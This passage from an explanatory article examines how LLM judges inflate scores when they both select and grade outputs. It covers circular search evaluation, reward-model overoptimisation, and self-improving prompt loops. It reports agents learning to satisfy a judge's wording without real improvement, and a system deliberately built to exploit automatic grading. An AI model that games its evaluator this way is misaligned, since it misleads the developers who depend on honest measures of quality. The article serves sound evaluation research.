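| The judge that chose it, using its original score | 1.46 | 0.73 |
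| The same judge in a fresh call | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| A held-out judge whose taste correlates at 0.5 with the first judge's | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| A held-out judge with unrelated errors | 0.73 | 0 |

The second row may make the fresh call look better than it is. In the earlier voting tests on MiniMax and Qwen3, a judge's errors were strongly correlated from one vote to the next, which suggests that taste can make up much more than half of the error. The last row is also hard to achieve, because accurate models share many of their errors even when they come from different developers.

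A held-out judge may still be too lenient or too strict overall, which a developer can detect only with reference labels. But it isn't especially likely to overrate the chosen answer. This suggests that a developer with two unrelated judges should usually use the more accurate one to choose answers, since the choosing judge's errors affect which answer the user gets. Noise in the other judge's grades matters less, because it averages out over many questions.

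Developers also use scores to choose between prompts or whole systems. Part of the error in those scores is then due to chance in which test questions they used. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, removes this part by picking the best prompt on one half of the test, grading it on the other half, and then swapping the halves. It applied the method to 12 searches for prompts that detect toxic text. After this correction, the best prompt in each search was on average no better than the one the optimiser had already chosen. Splitting the questions doesn't remove the effect of a judge's preferences, though, because the same judge would grade both halves.

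### Circular evaluation in search

This problem arises in search, where one model can both rank passages and grade the ranking. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, studied UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. In a 2024 search competition, UMBRELA's grades ranked the entries much as human grades did. For the top 60 systems, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.84 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

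Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results before UMBRELA graded them. Kendall's τ fell to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, so UMBRELA's grades and human grades put seven of the ten pairs in opposite order.

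Reordering the results improved the systems' scores under human grading. UMBRELA was useful for choosing passages but could no longer measure how good the choice was. Its near-perfect scores were almost automatic, because the systems had sorted their passages by the same labels later used to grade them. New labels from a fresh call to GPT-4o would have inflated the scores somewhat less.

The effect on the ranking of good systems is less clear. UMBRELA already ordered the top 20 poorly, with a τ of 0.51, which fell only to 0.44. People had graded only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

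Clarke and Dietz also entered the real competition with a system they had designed to exploit automatic grading. It came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. Their system used GPT-4o with different instructions from UMBRELA's, so changing the prompt isn't enough to make a judge independent.

A different model may still inflate the score somewhat if it comes from the same family as the judge that chose the answer, or from a family with similar preferences. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight models that reorder search results into judges and had each one grade the rankings from all eight. The judges rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models in the same family. Judges that don't reason before answering also preferred other non-reasoning families to the one family that does reason.

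Scores can also be inflated when the model that writes the marking scheme helped produce the answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models write lists of questions that a good report should answer, then scored 59 report-writing systems by how many they answered. Ten of the systems used a tool that plans its reports around similar questions written by Llama. When Llama also wrote the test questions, those ten got inflated scores. The resulting ranking had a correlation (τ) of 0.32 with the ranking from human-written questions, compared with 0.73 when Claude wrote the test questions.

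Circularity is a plausible cause, but Llama's questions were also less tailored to users' requests. When people both wrote the questions and graded the reports, the Claude and Llama versions matched the human ranking equally well overall (0.505), although Claude's ordered the top systems more accurately.

### When the advantage survives a new judge

An advantage measured by the judge that did the choosing can also hold up under other judges. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, searched for good prompts by having Llama 3.3 70B compare the answers that different prompts produced. On one set of questions, Llama also gave the final grades, from 1 to 5, and their method led an earlier one by 0.18 points. When four judges from other model families graded the same answers, the lead ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 points and averaged 0.15.

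Most of the lead therefore wasn't specific to Llama. But the earlier method also used a language model to choose its prompts, so both methods' scores may have been inflated by similar amounts, which would cancel out in the comparison. The researchers also regraded ten random prompts from each method, not just the winning prompts, whose scores should be the most inflated. The graders had reference answers, so their own preferences had less effect on the grades.

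The same study has better evidence that the judge's choices improved accuracy. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with answer keys, the prompts it chose were more accurate than those from other methods that used no labels. The search did badly where the judge was weak. On a geometry task, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the right one only 59% of the time, and the prompt the search settled on was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one chosen with labels. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the right answer 87% of the time, and the search found better prompts with it as the judge.

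### What happens under more pressure?

Best-of-four selection puts little pressure on a judge. A developer can apply far more by generating hundreds of candidates or by training a model to maximise the judge's score. The classic study of this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), examined reward models, which are judges built to supply scores for training. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarises the study's best-of-N result. As the number of candidates, N, grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the "gold" score, which stands for true quality, peaks and then falls.

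The simple model with normal errors can't produce that fall, because a higher score in that model always means higher expected quality. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must be especially large among the answers with the highest scores. This could happen if a long search turns up unusual answers that the judge overrates.

A stronger judge can delay the problem. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that extra effort in judging helped little when there were only one or two candidate answers. With 16 to 64 candidates, a weaker judge increasingly picked the wrong one, while the stronger judge still benefited from having more to choose from.

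Self-improving systems repeat the selection many times. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and bank customers' requests, and for solving maths problems. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting.

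When the test had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found similar inflation in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. The table shows GEPA's results with a 16-question test.

| Task | Gain on the tool's own test (points) | Gain on held-out questions (points) |
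|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |

These systems used answer keys, so their scores were inflated by reusing a small test. A larger test can mostly fix that problem, but it can't remove inflation caused by a judge's own preferences.

A small audit, which scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm an improvement of a few points. None of the stricter rules tested for accepting a new version reliably improved the final results.

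### Agents that learn to satisfy the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment, this time with language models as judges in much of the work. In one case, the judge passed 23.1% of the agent's explanations at first and 80.0% later. The agent had become no better at finding defects, and its explanations had only moved closer to the judge's preferred wording.

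Label errors also made the agent worse. A data-processing bug had marked a faulty contract as compliant, so the judge penalised the agent for correctly reporting the fault, and the optimiser then deleted the agent's correct rules. A single wrong label would hardly affect an ordinary evaluation, but here the optimiser used it to change the agent.

Held-out cases offer some protection. On the largest set, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for improvement and by 10.5 on the 19 held back. This suggests that the agent hadn't simply memorised the cases. But a language model judged both groups, so a change that matched its preferences would have raised both pass rates.

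Wahi recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice and leaving the final decision to fixed checks that the judge can't overrule. One such check is a test case that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The evidence comes from one developer's systems, with small test sets and mostly single runs. The models in the loop were also similar in ability, so the evidence doesn't show whether a much stronger judge would have resisted longer.

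Repeatedly revising answers in response to a judge's feedback can make them worse, even when nothing is maximising a score. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after reading a judge's criticisms, while a program checked how many of the user's requirements each answer met. The judge saw the answers but not the requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. When the model revised its work without feedback, it ended at 89.9%.

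The judge's complaints made the model spoil much more correct work, though it still fixed mistakes. In a larger one-round test, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements after seeing the complaints but broke 331 that it had already met, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without feedback. When the judge could see the requirements, results improved in every round, by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2. These experiments varied what the judge saw but not how strong it was.

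### The case for judge-driven loops

Many tasks have no answer key, and a loop guided by a judge may be the only affordable way to improve results on them automatically. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this case with a system called MADE, which breaks a request into specific requirements, such as that a chart have a title. A weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes four solutions. The stronger GPT-4o marks each requirement as met or not and suggests changes, and the weaker model revises the best solutions over three rounds.

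On a set of software projects, MADE's loop raised the share of requirements met from 48.5% to 61.9%, a gain of 13.4 points. The paper's headline comparison is with the best rival system, which met 39.9%, but MADE was already well ahead of that before the loop began. On hard instructions with several constraints, 95% of answers met all of them, compared with 72% for a single answer from GPT-4.1-nano.

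The share of software projects solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. Those percentages are consistent with a drop from two projects to one out of 55, so the fall may be due to chance, but the extra requirements didn't lead to more finished projects.

The paper's other two benchmarks are weaker evidence because the judge agent supplied the scores, which probably inflated the gains somewhat. MADE's average score on a set of reasoning and language tasks rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and its charts scored 59.9 out of 100, compared with 46.2 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1-mini. The chart score fell to 54.3 when the weaker model received only the judge's scores, without its written suggestions. The suggestions apparently helped, though perhaps partly by showing the weaker model what this judge scores highly.

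The team also tested the judge's stability by adding noise to the charts or raising the randomness of its output. Its scores barely changed, and about 90% of their variance came from differences between the charts. These tests didn't measure whether the judge's preferences were sound. A judge this stable would repeat most of its errors in a fresh call, which makes a held-out judge even more necessary.

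MADE's specific requirements are probably its best protection against inflated grades. A judge's preferences matter less when it checks whether a chart has a title than when it rates the whole chart. To test for inflation, a developer could run a loop like this and have people, or an unrelated judge, grade a sample of the first and last versions. If these grades rose much less than the loop's own, most of the apparent progress would be inflation.

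### How long does a judge stay reliable?

When a loop works, the generator gets better, and the judge then has to grade answers unlike those it was tested or trained on. The same happens when a developer replaces an old generator with a new one. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges handle this change.

They trained three models to judge olympiad-style maths answers, using pairs of one right and one wrong answer. They trained some judges on answers from weaker generators, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others on answers from stronger ones, which solved about 45%. They scored the judges by the same strict rule as JudgeBench, under which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions, with the most successful of the three training methods.

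| Judge | Accuracy on weaker generators' answers | Accuracy on stronger generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Trained on weaker generators | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Trained on stronger generators | 57.6% | 59.3% |

All the judges trained on weaker generators' answers did worse on stronger generators' answers, regardless of model or training method. But in the table, the untrained judge's accuracy fell by 3.0 points, almost as much as the trained judge's 3.2. The trained judge's accuracy probably fell mostly because stronger generators' mistakes are harder to spot, with training on weak answers adding little to the drop.

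Retraining on the stronger generators' answers still raised accuracy on those answers, by 4 points here and by up to 7.6 points for the largest judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gains were small when the judges only learned to imitate correct verdicts. Retrained judges were about as accurate as before on the old generators' answers, so a developer can usually replace the old judge without losing much.

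A trained judge's accuracy also depends on whether it has seen the questions before. The Llama judge trained on weaker generators was right on 63.4% of new answers to questions it had seen in training, but on only 58.5% when the questions were new too. Testing a trained judge on familiar questions will therefore overstate how well it grades answers to new ones. Singh and colleagues used fairly small judges and only maths problems, and they didn't test generators that had been optimised against the judge. Answers from those generators would probably be harder to grade, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones that this judge tends to accept.
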